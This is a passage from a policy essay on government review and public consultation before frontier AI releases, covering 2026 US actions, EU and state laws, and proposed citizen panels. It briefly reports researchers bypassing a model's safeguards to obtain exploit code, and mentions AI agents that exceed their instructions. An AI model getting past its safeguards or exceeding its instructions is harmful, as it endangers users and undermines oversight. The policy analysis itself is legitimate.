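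Lawsuits add to the delay. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours faster permitting, examined 387 federal appeals court cases from 2013 to 2022 in *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024). The agencies won about 80% of them, but the appeals ended an average of 4.2 years after the permit was issued. Cases that reach an appeals court are the hardest to resolve, so the typical project loses far less time. Work can also continue during a lawsuit unless a judge stops it.

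Fear of lawsuits can slow an environmental review before anyone sues. *Permitting Comments for Senate Environment and Public Works Committee*, by the renewable energy industry group ACORE, argues that agencies write longer studies to make them "litigation-proof". However, the advocacy group Center for Progressive Reform finds that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of a project's delay, and cites a 2011 congressional report that found little data to show otherwise.

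The years spent on these studies would be easier to justify if the studies made projects less harmful, but the evidence for that is weaker and consists mostly of case studies. In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), the political scientist Serge Taylor described how the law changed the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service from within. Both agencies hired environmental specialists to write their statements, and project planners then had to listen to them, partly because outside groups could sue if they didn't.

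Agencies also change projects to avoid a full statement. If a new road would destroy a wetland, the agency can move the road or promise to restore a wetland elsewhere, and then declare that the remaining effects aren't significant, so that a shorter review is enough. CEQ reports that about 99% of federal environmental reviews end without a full statement, and at the US Department of Transportation the middle tier of review averaged 9.6 months in recent years. Nobody knows how many of those projects changed to qualify for the shorter process, though most were probably routine from the start.

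Recent changes in American law were meant to speed up environmental reviews and have made them harder to challenge. In 2023 Congress set a two-year deadline for impact statements, which agencies can extend. In May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that judges must give agencies substantial freedom to decide what a statement covers. Two months later, Congress let project sponsors pay a fee for a one-year deadline. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) also withdrew the regulations that had governed reviews across the government since the 1970s, and confirmed the withdrawal in January 2026. Agencies now rely on their own procedures, and several no longer require public comment on every draft statement. CEQ's figures end in 2024, so they can't show whether these changes saved time or made the reviews worse.

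Even the faster reviews would be far too slow for AI. A developer that trained a new frontier model every 120 days would finish six more during a 2.2-year review.

### Timing, information, remedy and breadth

Decision-makers adapt before they consult, which makes the effect of consultation hard to measure. Suppose a developer plans 100 releases. Because it expects objections, it adds safeguards to 20 of them before consulting anyone, then changes another five in response to comments. A researcher who compares each proposal with the final release will credit consultation with five changes when it caused 25.

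The record can also overstate how much consultation changed. A developer that wants to give a model to 50% of its users could propose giving it to 80%, then agree to 50% after hearing objections. The record would show a large concession even though the developer did what it had planned from the start.

Researchers can deal with this problem by comparing similar decision-makers with and without a duty to consult. Only the German and Finnish studies do this. Their results include anything managers did in anticipation of workers' views, so researchers can attribute effects on investment and productivity to worker representation. The studies of rulemaking, drug approvals and environmental review have no comparable group without the duty, so they can't show what agencies would have decided on their own.

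The FDA case suggests that a legal remedy may do more to keep agencies consulting than to make them follow the advice. The FDA followed most of its committees' advice although nobody could force it to, but it stopped asking them about most new drugs. An agency that skipped notice and comment on an ordinary rule would risk losing the rule in court. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two duties differ in many other ways and the FDA may have had good reasons to send fewer drugs to committees. The drawback of a legal remedy is clearer, since opponents who can go to court can delay a project for years even when they eventually lose.

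**Timing.** None of these studies varies the date of consultation alone, so they can't show how much it would help to consult earlier. They do suggest looking for influence at an early stage, since lobbyists approach agencies before a draft exists and environmental specialists change a project while its planners are still working on it. The FDA's late approvals also show that advice goes out of date, so a committee that opposed a model's release to selected partners should get another vote before the developer offers an improved version to everyone.

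Anyone can comment on a federal rule, but in the rules that Yackee and Yackee studied, only business commenters had much influence. Open consultation therefore doesn't guarantee that agencies will weigh every group's views equally. A small expert panel avoids a flood of company comments but gives more power to whoever picks its members. The evidence doesn't show which approach leads to better decisions, because researchers have compared votes and comments with what agencies did, not with how many people were later harmed or helped.

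The Finnish study provides the best evidence that a body with little formal power can improve decisions by passing on what its members know. The workers in that study saw the firm's problems every day, whereas outsiders advising on an AI release would start with much less knowledge. FDA committees partly avoid this disadvantage because they see trial results and the agency's own analysis, which may disagree with the company's.

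## Government review before release

A government can test a model before its release instead of waiting for outsiders to object to it. The testers' powers can range from commenting on a release to forbidding it. By the end of 2026, the United States and the European Union had each gained or used such powers, but no law in either required a developer to get approval before releasing a frontier model.

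| Regime | Trigger | Reviewer | Time allowed | What the public learns | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of June 2026 | High score on a secret test of hacking ability | National Security Agency and others | Up to 30 days | Nothing required | No |
| US testing agreements | Developer shares a model | A centre in the Commerce Department | As agreed | Test reports, until mid-2026 | No |
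| US export controls | Officials see a security risk | Commerce Department | No fixed time | Whatever either side discloses | Yes, for foreign users |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or designation | European Commission | No review required before release | A list of covered models | Yes, by restriction or withdrawal |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations | The developer, which reports to the state | No waiting period | The developer's safety framework and a report on each new model | No |

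### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

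The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. A participating developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to the model, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will use it early. Section 3(c) states that none of this authorises a compulsory licence or permit.

Under Trump's executive order on AI cyber threats, the government gets access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. The public gets the model after those partners, and the order doesn't limit how long the partners may have it before then. Many accounts, including *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026), instead describe a 30-day review before release.

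Because the test measures only hacking, the order would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone design a disease.

An earlier draft of the order was more demanding, giving the government 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it. Mitchell reports that he did so after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders.

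The government already had a way to test models. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give a small institute in the Commerce Department access to major models before and after release. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It can tell a developer what it finds, but it cannot delay a launch.

### Two interrupted launches

The government intervened in two launches before the framework existed.

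| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the executive order |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI gives GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
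| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |
| 4 August | Officials go over the finished framework with selected companies |

The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21pm on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. A law firm's account on Mondaq reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality that quickly, so it cut off everyone. The Mondaq account calls the directive the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model.

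Officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this revealed no special danger, because all eight other models the company tested, including some much weaker ones, could write the same code. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it reports that CAISI's researchers found the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

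Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to several conditions. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote publicly that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

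Export controls worked quickly, but they are badly suited to judging a release because they depend on who uses a model, not on how dangerous it is. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have kept selling Fable 5 to every American, including criminals. The Commerce Department also acted three days after the release. If a developer had published its model's weights, it could not have withdrawn them by then.

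OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). A source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Officials approved the first users through a process in which OpenAI sent names and the government gave feedback (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called the arrangement a short-term step and argued that it kept the best tools from people who defend computer systems, among others.

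CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. The public launch came 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission to launch, but a White House official replied that no such permission was "required or granted".

### Was it voluntary?

OpenAI could lawfully have refused, but it had just seen the government force Anthropic's best models off the market. Suppose a two-week delay would cost a developer $100m and a similar ban would cost it $1bn. The developer will accept the delay if it thinks refusing carries more than a 10% chance of a ban. A government that can impose such a ban can therefore get most of what a licensing law would give it without having one.

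Critics on both sides of American politics reached this conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank sympathetic to the technology industry, argues that the order created an involuntary approval system in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, agrees and argues that this starkly contradicts section 3(c). Formally, it does not, because section 3(c) limits only the order's own provisions, and another section preserves agencies' existing legal powers.

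Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a compulsory permit scheme with no basis in statute. But a court can rule only if someone sues, and neither developer did; Anthropic negotiated instead. According to Mondaq, Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access to Anthropic's models, did sue.

### A framework that few have read

On 4 August, officials went over the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that staff from the chipmaker Nvidia took part and that uninvited companies didn't learn what the framework contains. The White House had still not published it by 13 October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covers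 and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

On 16 October CAISI, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency issued general advice, listing ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that exceed their instructions. These include assessing the risk before a training run begins, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. But CAISI no longer publishes its findings on particular models. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, writes that the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop a few days after Trump signed the order.

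De Mooy accepts that a government may reasonably review these models and keep its test methods secret, but she objects to secrecy about everything else. Under export rules for encryption, for example, the key length that triggers a review has long been public, while officials have kept their methods classified. She wants the government to publish the kinds of capability that trigger an AI review, set a deadline for completing it, and let the release go ahead if officials do nothing by then. A developer would receive written reasons for the decision and could appeal to another authority. The public would get yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

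### Europe and the American states

The European Union's AI Act relies on duties and penalties instead of prior approval. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties took effect in August 2025.

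The Commission gained its powers to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. A developer with $60bn of turnover could owe $1.8bn, which is more than it earns from the release in the running example. But the developer may release the model first and argue with the Commission afterwards.

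California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500m must publish a safety framework and, by the time they release a new frontier model, a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risk. They must also summarise for the state the risks from internal use, which most release rules don't cover. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

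The law's maximum penalty is $1m per violation, which a developer could treat as a minor cost of a $1bn release. The law is mainly meant to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach in which developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. Singer, Bateman and colleagues expect that evidence to help legislators write better rules later, and note that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

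New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. Illinois' SB 315 is also a disclosure law.

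If a law applies above a set number of training operations, a developer can know in advance whether it is covered, which it can't under the NSA's secret test. However, De Mooy points out that a developer can plan its training to stay just below the limit. Better algorithms produce stronger models from fewer operations, and further training can add dangerous abilities with little extra computation. De Mooy would use the count only to decide which models to examine more closely.

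### Private regulators under a government licence

Most governments lack the staff to examine frontier models closely. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the law professor Gillian Hadfield proposed that private companies do much of the work. Their scheme has four steps:

1. The government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
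2. It licenses private regulators that show they can achieve that result.
3. Every developer must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
4. The government checks the regulators' results and withdraws the licence of any that fails.

Competition should encourage private regulators to find cheaper and better methods, but it also gives them a reason to be lenient with their customers. If a regulator's business is worth $100m and leniency would bring in another $20m of profit a year, deterring it would require at least a 20% chance each year that the government catches the regulator and withdraws its licence.

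That might be possible with self-driving cars, which have enough accidents for the government to compare regulators. It would be much harder with the disaster in the running example. If each regulator supervised ten models, each with a 1% chance of disaster, about nine in ten regulators would have no disasters. The government would have to judge the regulators' methods, which would require much of the expertise it hoped to get from them.

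Ball's proposal, a version of which appeared in California's SB 813, also uses licensed private bodies. Developers would join voluntarily in return for protection from some lawsuits, whereas Clark and Hadfield would require every developer to take part. California's AB 1405, as the State Assembly passed it in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. Such a register could expose dishonest auditors, but it would not give auditors the power to stop a release.

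### Proposals for a power to block

In early June 2026, shortly before Anthropic released Fable 5, Amodei called for the government to have the power to block unsafe public releases. Within days, the government stopped one of Anthropic's releases. Anthropic replied that it still supported this power, but only under a law with a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

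In his essay of 30 November, he proposes extending the power to training and internal use, which would cover harm that occurs before a model has any customers.

Members of Congress had several plans by early December.

| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Require an NSA review before release | Introduced in the House on 10 November; in committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Require safety plans, incident reports and outside reviews | In the House; its sponsor is rewriting it |
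| Senate negotiators' draft | Let the federal government block unsafe models | Under negotiation in September |

Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler proposed the American AI Security Act. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would have the NSA examine whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The review would take 30 days and could be extended by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

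*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, the Democrat behind the FRONTIER Act, may proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Her new version would require audits and disclosures when AI systems help build their successors. The Center for American Progress cites an AI Kill Switch Act as an early attempt to address the government's power to restrict models.

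Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a bill that every Democrat supported, they would need the votes of about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override him. A statute could also face constitutional challenges. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) raises the question of how the law should treat software as expression, and a court that considered model weights speech might not let the government block their publication.

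### Secret rules and political favours

A company that knows the government's threshold for review can test for it during training and fix problems early. A competitor that hasn't seen the rules may discover only after training that they cover its model, and then lose a month or two. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the framework, and that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wants the framework published. Publishing the thresholds would remove this advantage without revealing the tests, though large companies could still bear the cost of compliance more easily.

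Early access can be worth even more than early knowledge of the rules. De Mooy writes that about 100 organisations had early access by August, under unpublished criteria. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration naming the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, a trusted partner before an election. It presents no evidence that this has happened, but the secrecy would make such a choice hard to detect.

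Officials can also demand favours in return for approval. The free-market James Madison Institute warns that they might begin with concessions that serve the public and later use the same leverage to restrict speech. The administration had a motive to punish Anthropic, which was already fighting the Defense Department in court over the company's refusal to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. But the Amazon report also gave the administration a security reason to act, and the Center for American Progress concedes that the export controls may have been legitimate. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether officials would have treated another company the same way. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration, called the approvals "opaque, almost vibes-based", PYMNTS reports.

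One remedy is to move the decision to a civilian agency, where Trahan argues in Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, that people could see and question AI oversight. The Center for American Progress would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, provided that the executive disclosed the restriction, courts could review it, and perhaps Congress could overturn it. These checks would make favouritism riskier, but judges tend to defer to officials who cite secret intelligence. To test such a claim, a judge would need access to the secret evidence and perhaps help from an expert with a security clearance.

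### Delay and foreign rivals

Reviews delay a model's benefits. Suppose the model in the running example would deliver its $3bn of benefit evenly over a year, after which a better model would replace it. A 30-day review would cost society about $250m, which is worth paying if the review cuts the chance of the $500bn disaster by more than 0.05 percentage points, for instance from 1% to 0.94%. A 60-day review would have to cut it by twice as much. For a model with only a 0.01% chance of disaster, even a perfect 30-day review would cost more than it saved, so the choice of which models to review matters as much as the length of the review.

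RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the June interventions could slow American innovation and help Chinese developers sell competing models. A single 30-day review of each public release would use up part of American developers' short market lead, but wouldn't slow research if developers could keep using their models internally. Controls on training and internal use would reduce that lead more.

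Foreign customers may worry more about losing a service without warning than about a planned month of review. Mondaq's account questions whether businesses abroad can still rely on American models that may disappear after a policy change in Washington. A hospital or bank can plan around a review that happens before it adopts a model more easily than around a Friday evening order to switch the model off.

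A review also does less good if a foreign developer will soon publish an equivalent model with open weights, because blocking the American model then only provides time for repairs. A permanent block would need other governments to cooperate.

### What the reviewer stands to gain or lose

Developers may release too much because others bear most of the harm. Reviewers don't bear most of the harm either, nor do they get most of the benefit. An official may lose her career for approving a model that causes a disaster, but face only a few complaints for blocking a good one.

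Suppose a government reviewer would lose 100 points if a disaster happened, on a scale that includes her job, reputation and conscience. She will approve a model if the chance of disaster multiplied by 100 is less than the number of points she would lose by refusing.

| Cost to the official of refusing | She approves if the chance of disaster is below |
|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 0.1% |
| 0.6 points | 0.6% |
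| 5 points | 5% |

Government reviewers can be too cautious or too lenient, depending on who can punish them. Suppose society would accept a risk of at most 0.6% from releasing a model. A reviewer who loses almost nothing by refusing will block many models below that limit. If the developer can get her dismissed, she will approve models far above it.

CAISI's staff seem more likely to be pressured than to be too independent. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the centre still had no permanent head in November, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally. Some people think closer ties could bring the centre more attention and money, but such ties would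 also make it harder for the centre to refuse a model that the president wanted released.

Short tenures also lead officials to accept too much risk. If an official will probably have left before a disaster happens, and people would blame her only half the time, the highest risk she will accept doubles. An official who should stop at 0.6% will then accept 1.2%. She is like Olson's insecure ruler, who ignores anything that will happen after he falls.

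The centre also has a small budget of $10m a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, so its reviewers depend heavily on the developer's own engineers and computing power. Some reviewers will also hope to work for a developer later. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Dean Ball, who contributed to *Trust but Verify*, have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI respectively. Neither was reviewing models for the government, and the report discloses both moves, but the moves show how readily developers recruit from the small group of people who understand the subject.

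The NSA has more money and expertise, and different interests. It sees any powerful hacking model that a developer submits early, and it could use what it learns against foreign networks as well as to protect American ones. This gives it a reason to want such models built and to keep their best abilities away from everyone else. It has less reason to worry about a model that spreads disinformation or encourages suicide. The government is also a large customer for AI and has considered taking shares in developers. Refusing a release would reduce the value of the developer.

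Better rules could bring the reviewer's interests closer to the public's. An agency head with a fixed term would lose less by refusing a powerful company. A duty to publish refusals, with reasons, would expose an official who blocked models merely to protect herself. Gottheimer's deadline also limits that kind of caution, but it lets a timid official approve a dangerous model by doing nothing. Requiring a signed decision in every case, and making the agency report each missed deadline to Congress, would make it harder for her to avoid responsibility.

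## A duty to consult the public before releasing a model

No AI developer appears to be legally required to consult the public before releasing a model. Europe's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the American executive order of June 2026 all give officials some role, but none requires developers to consult the public first. Several developers have voluntarily asked the public how AI should behave, but they kept the release decision for themselves.

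### What developers have asked the public

Anthropic's experiment went furthest, because it trained a model on the answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults proposed rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's rules. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

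They ranked the statements by "group-aware consensus". Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. Suppose one group has two thirds of the participants. If 95% of that group and 50% of the smaller one support a rule, it has 80% support overall but scores only 0.48. A rule with 75% support in each group scores 0.56 and ranks higher. A minority that strongly dislikes a rule can therefore keep it out.

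Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their rules. One followed the company's own constitution, the written principles it uses in training, and the other followed the public's. The two sets of rules shared about half their ideas. The model with the public's rules showed less social bias on all nine measures and did equally well at maths and language. Both models were small, to save time and computing, and were only for research. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

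In 2023 OpenAI offered outside teams ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic decision-making. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that OpenAI limited the experiments to questions of model behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), many of the teams found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from day to day, and some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI.

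OpenAI then formed a team to continue the work. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive prompts. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the changes that the disagreements suggested, postponed some and rejected others. It didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched their views.

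Meta has held the largest discussions. *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024) describes a forum where more than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States questioned experts and debated how chatbots should treat users. Their views on some questions moved by as much as 20.5%. Broxmeyer, a governance director at Meta, says only that the company's teams had been reviewing the results.

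Since 2020, Meta's Oversight Board has reviewed the company's decisions about content, such as whether to remove a post. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026), who used to work at Meta, calls the board proof that an independent body can settle questions that companies struggle with. But the board's members are experts, and judging a single post is much easier than judging a model that nobody has used yet.

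Companies have continued these exercises without giving the public more power. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents at a forum. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, lists six participating companies, including Meta and Microsoft, and says more will join a second forum in 2026. The people consulted were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but wanted safeguards, such as a final say over medical or financial tasks. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports these findings but names no decision that changed because of them.

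Rose says companies and governments treated many of the early exercises as "nice to have" and kept them separate from their main decisions. He sees more promise in newer public assemblies on AI, such as those in Utah and Snohomish.

### Resourced Authority

Another proposal would give people power over an AI agent that is already at work. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, would let the people an agent affects decide, one period at a time, whether it may keep running and how much computing it gets. Each period has seven steps:

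1. Outside evaluators set a ceiling on the agent's computing, which no amount of public support can raise. The company that runs the agent posts a bond.
2. People pay into one of two pots, to authorise the agent or to halt it. They use a special currency, and each must be a verified, distinct person. The agent can't pay in.
3. At the deadline, the system takes the square root of each payment, adds up the roots in each pot and squares the two totals.
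4. The agent may run only if it is within its certified safety limits, support reaches a minimum, and support exceeds opposition by a set margin. It needs a larger margin to start than to continue.
5. If the agent may run, the payments go towards its computing and oversight, and its chips receive a licence that expires. If it may not, people get their money back with a bonus, which is larger for those who paid early.
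6. Participants also forecast whether the agent will behave acceptably, and earn rewards for good forecasts.
7. Afterwards, an auditor or a court-like body decides whether the agent did harm, and people can challenge the finding. If it did, the bond goes to the objectors it harmed.

The square roots make the number of supporters count for more than their wealth. In an example from Chandra and colleagues, five supporters pay 4 each and one objector pays 36. Support is (5 × 2)², or 100, and opposition is 36, so the supporters win although they paid only 20 in total. Suppose the agent needs a margin of 50 to start and 20 to continue. The margin is 64, so it starts. If one supporter drops out in the next period, the margin falls to 28 and the agent continues. If two drop out, support and opposition are equal and it stops.

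People can easily abuse the formula by colluding. If the objector secretly gives 6 to each of six friends, their payments count as (6 × √6)², or 216, which is more than 100. Chandra and colleagues assume that some other system prevents this.

Because of the refund, people who pay to support running the agent don't lose money if their side fails. But if the bonus for failing is too large, supporters will prefer to fail. For example, if the agent is worth 10 to a supporter who paid 4, she gains 6 if it runs, so a bonus of 7 would make her prefer that it didn't.

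Forecasts need a scoring rule that rewards honesty. One common rule deducts 100 points times the square of the error. Someone who believes there is a 20% chance of harm expects to lose 16 points by saying so, 20 by saying 0% and 25 by saying 50%. If nobody can establish what happened, the system compares each person's report with other people's. The forecasts inform the public, but whether the agent runs depends only on the payments.

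Chandra and colleagues restrict their scheme to agents with a definable group of affected people, reversible effects and checkable results. The agent must also run repeatedly, have supporters and opponents, and do more when it has more computing power. Their best candidates include an agent that allocates electricity in a city and one that runs shared scientific equipment. A regulator could require the scheme, a cooperative could choose it, or a laboratory could use a simpler version internally. The scheme excludes general-purpose chatbots, weapons and anything that could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, so it could not decide the release in the running example. It also has no solution for an agent that persuades voters to support it.

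Two of its ideas would still be useful in a consultation about a release. The first is that people's forecasts of what a model will do are separate from their views on whether they want it. The second is that public enthusiasm can't override a safety limit.

### A design for the running example

The closest precedent for a public body with some influence over frontier models is a proposal in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026). A council of 100 randomly chosen Americans, serving two-year terms, would spend three months learning about AI and then pick three constitutions for models. The federal government would buy only models that follow one of the three. Developers could decline to follow any of them, but they would give up federal contracts. The council would not consider release decisions, but a law could set up a similar panel that did.

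| Part of the duty | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A new model passes a published threshold for dangerous abilities; the duty covers sale, open weights and use inside the firm |
| Panel | 100 residents chosen by lot for two years, after three months of training |
| Expert support | Ten specialists employed by a public office, who may test the model and question the developer's staff |
| Evidence | Test results, safeguards, the release plan and any written objections from staff, all in confidence |
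| Time | 21 days for the panel's opinion, then up to seven for the developer's reply |
| Reply | The developer answers each objection in writing, and both documents become public without the dangerous details |
| Remedy | If the developer skips a step, a court can suspend the release and take the revenue from it |

If the panel misses its deadline, the developer may release the model. A court can't recall open weights, so a developer could publish them only after receiving a certificate that the consultation was complete.

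Suppose the experts tell the panel that the model in the running example has a 1% chance of causing the $500bn disaster, and that three months of tests and repairs would cut this to 0.3%. The panel votes 68 to 32 against an immediate release and recommends the repairs. If a better model will replace this one after a year, waiting three months loses a quarter of its $3bn benefit, but the repairs cut the expected harm from $5bn to $1.5bn. On average, society would gain $0.75bn instead of losing $2bn.

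### If the panel can only advise

The developer must read the panel's opinion and reply, but it may still release the model. Its choice depends largely on what it could lose in court. As before, suppose ignoring a written warning raises the developer's chance of being found negligent after a disaster from 20% to 80%. The table shows the developer's expected profit, leaving out the cost of the repairs.

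| Developer's choice | If it has $100bn of assets | If it has $20bn of assets |
|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no panel | $0.80bn | $0.96bn |
| Release now, against the panel's advice | $0.20bn | $0.84bn |
| Wait three months and make the repairs | $0.69bn | $0.74bn |

Without a panel, both developers would release immediately. The panel's advice persuades the richer developer to wait. The poorer developer has too little to lose, so it replies to the panel and releases the model anyway, and society loses $2bn on average.

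### If the panel can delay the release

Suppose the panel can also hold a release back for up to 90 days. The poorer developer now has to wait whether or not it repairs the model. Waiting is worth $0.59bn to it without repairs and $0.74bn with them, so it will repair the model if doing so costs less than about $150m.

If the repairs cost more, the developer will wait out the 90 days. The public would then face the same 1% risk and get three months less of the benefit, so society would lose $2.75bn, which is worse than with no delay. To prevent this, the delay should end early if the panel's experts confirm the repairs. If the developer still hasn't made them after 90 days, the case should go to a regulator that can block the release. This would allow time for a decision without giving the panel a permanent veto.

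A delay also costs society $0.75bn if the panel is wrong and the true risk is only 0.1%, and it adds very little safety. But when the panel is right and the developer makes the repairs, the delay improves the result by $2.75bn. On these figures, the power to delay is worthwhile if the panel's objections are right more than about 21% of the time.

### Secrecy

A hundred people will find it hard to keep a secret. If each has a 0.5% chance of leaking it, there is a 39% chance that at least one will, compared with 5% for ten people. The whole panel could therefore see the conclusions of the tests, while only the experts and ten members chosen by lot see the methods. A leak of the conclusions would embarrass the developer but would not show criminals how to misuse the model.

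The other 90 members would have to trust the ten, so the ten should change with each release. Members would also know about unannounced products of publicly traded companies, so the law would have to ban members from trading. The corporate forums offer no evidence on whether ordinary people would keep such secrets, because their participants discussed general questions about behaviour.

### Speed

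The full procedure takes 28 days, almost a quarter of the cycle for a developer that trains a new frontier model every 120 days. Running it during a 30-day government test would add no delay to the release, though the panel would need the government's early results. Developers should be able to fix a security flaw in an existing model without consulting anyone.

A much shorter period would save little and could make the panel's opinion less reliable. Participants in Meta's forum changed their minds after hearing from experts and one another, and OpenAI's grant teams found that opinions could shift from day to day. The panel should therefore vote at the end of the 21 days. Perhaps it should vote twice, a few days apart, to check that its view is stable.

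### Competence

Most panel members could not tell a good hacking test from a bad one. After problems in early trials of Anthropic's exercise, Huang and colleagues screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, even though participants only had to suggest rules for a chatbot. Screening the panel this way would make it less representative, so it would be better to train its members.

The panel would also have a narrower task than the objection implies, because specialists would estimate the chance of a disaster and the panel would decide only whether the benefits justify that risk. Engineers have no special expertise in how much risk other people should bear.

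The panel would still need to know which specialists to trust. The public office could score their forecasts of things that happen often, such as how many times users get past a model's safeguards in its first three months. A bad record on those questions would be a reason to doubt a specialist, though a good one wouldn't prove that they can judge a 1% chance of disaster.

### Capture

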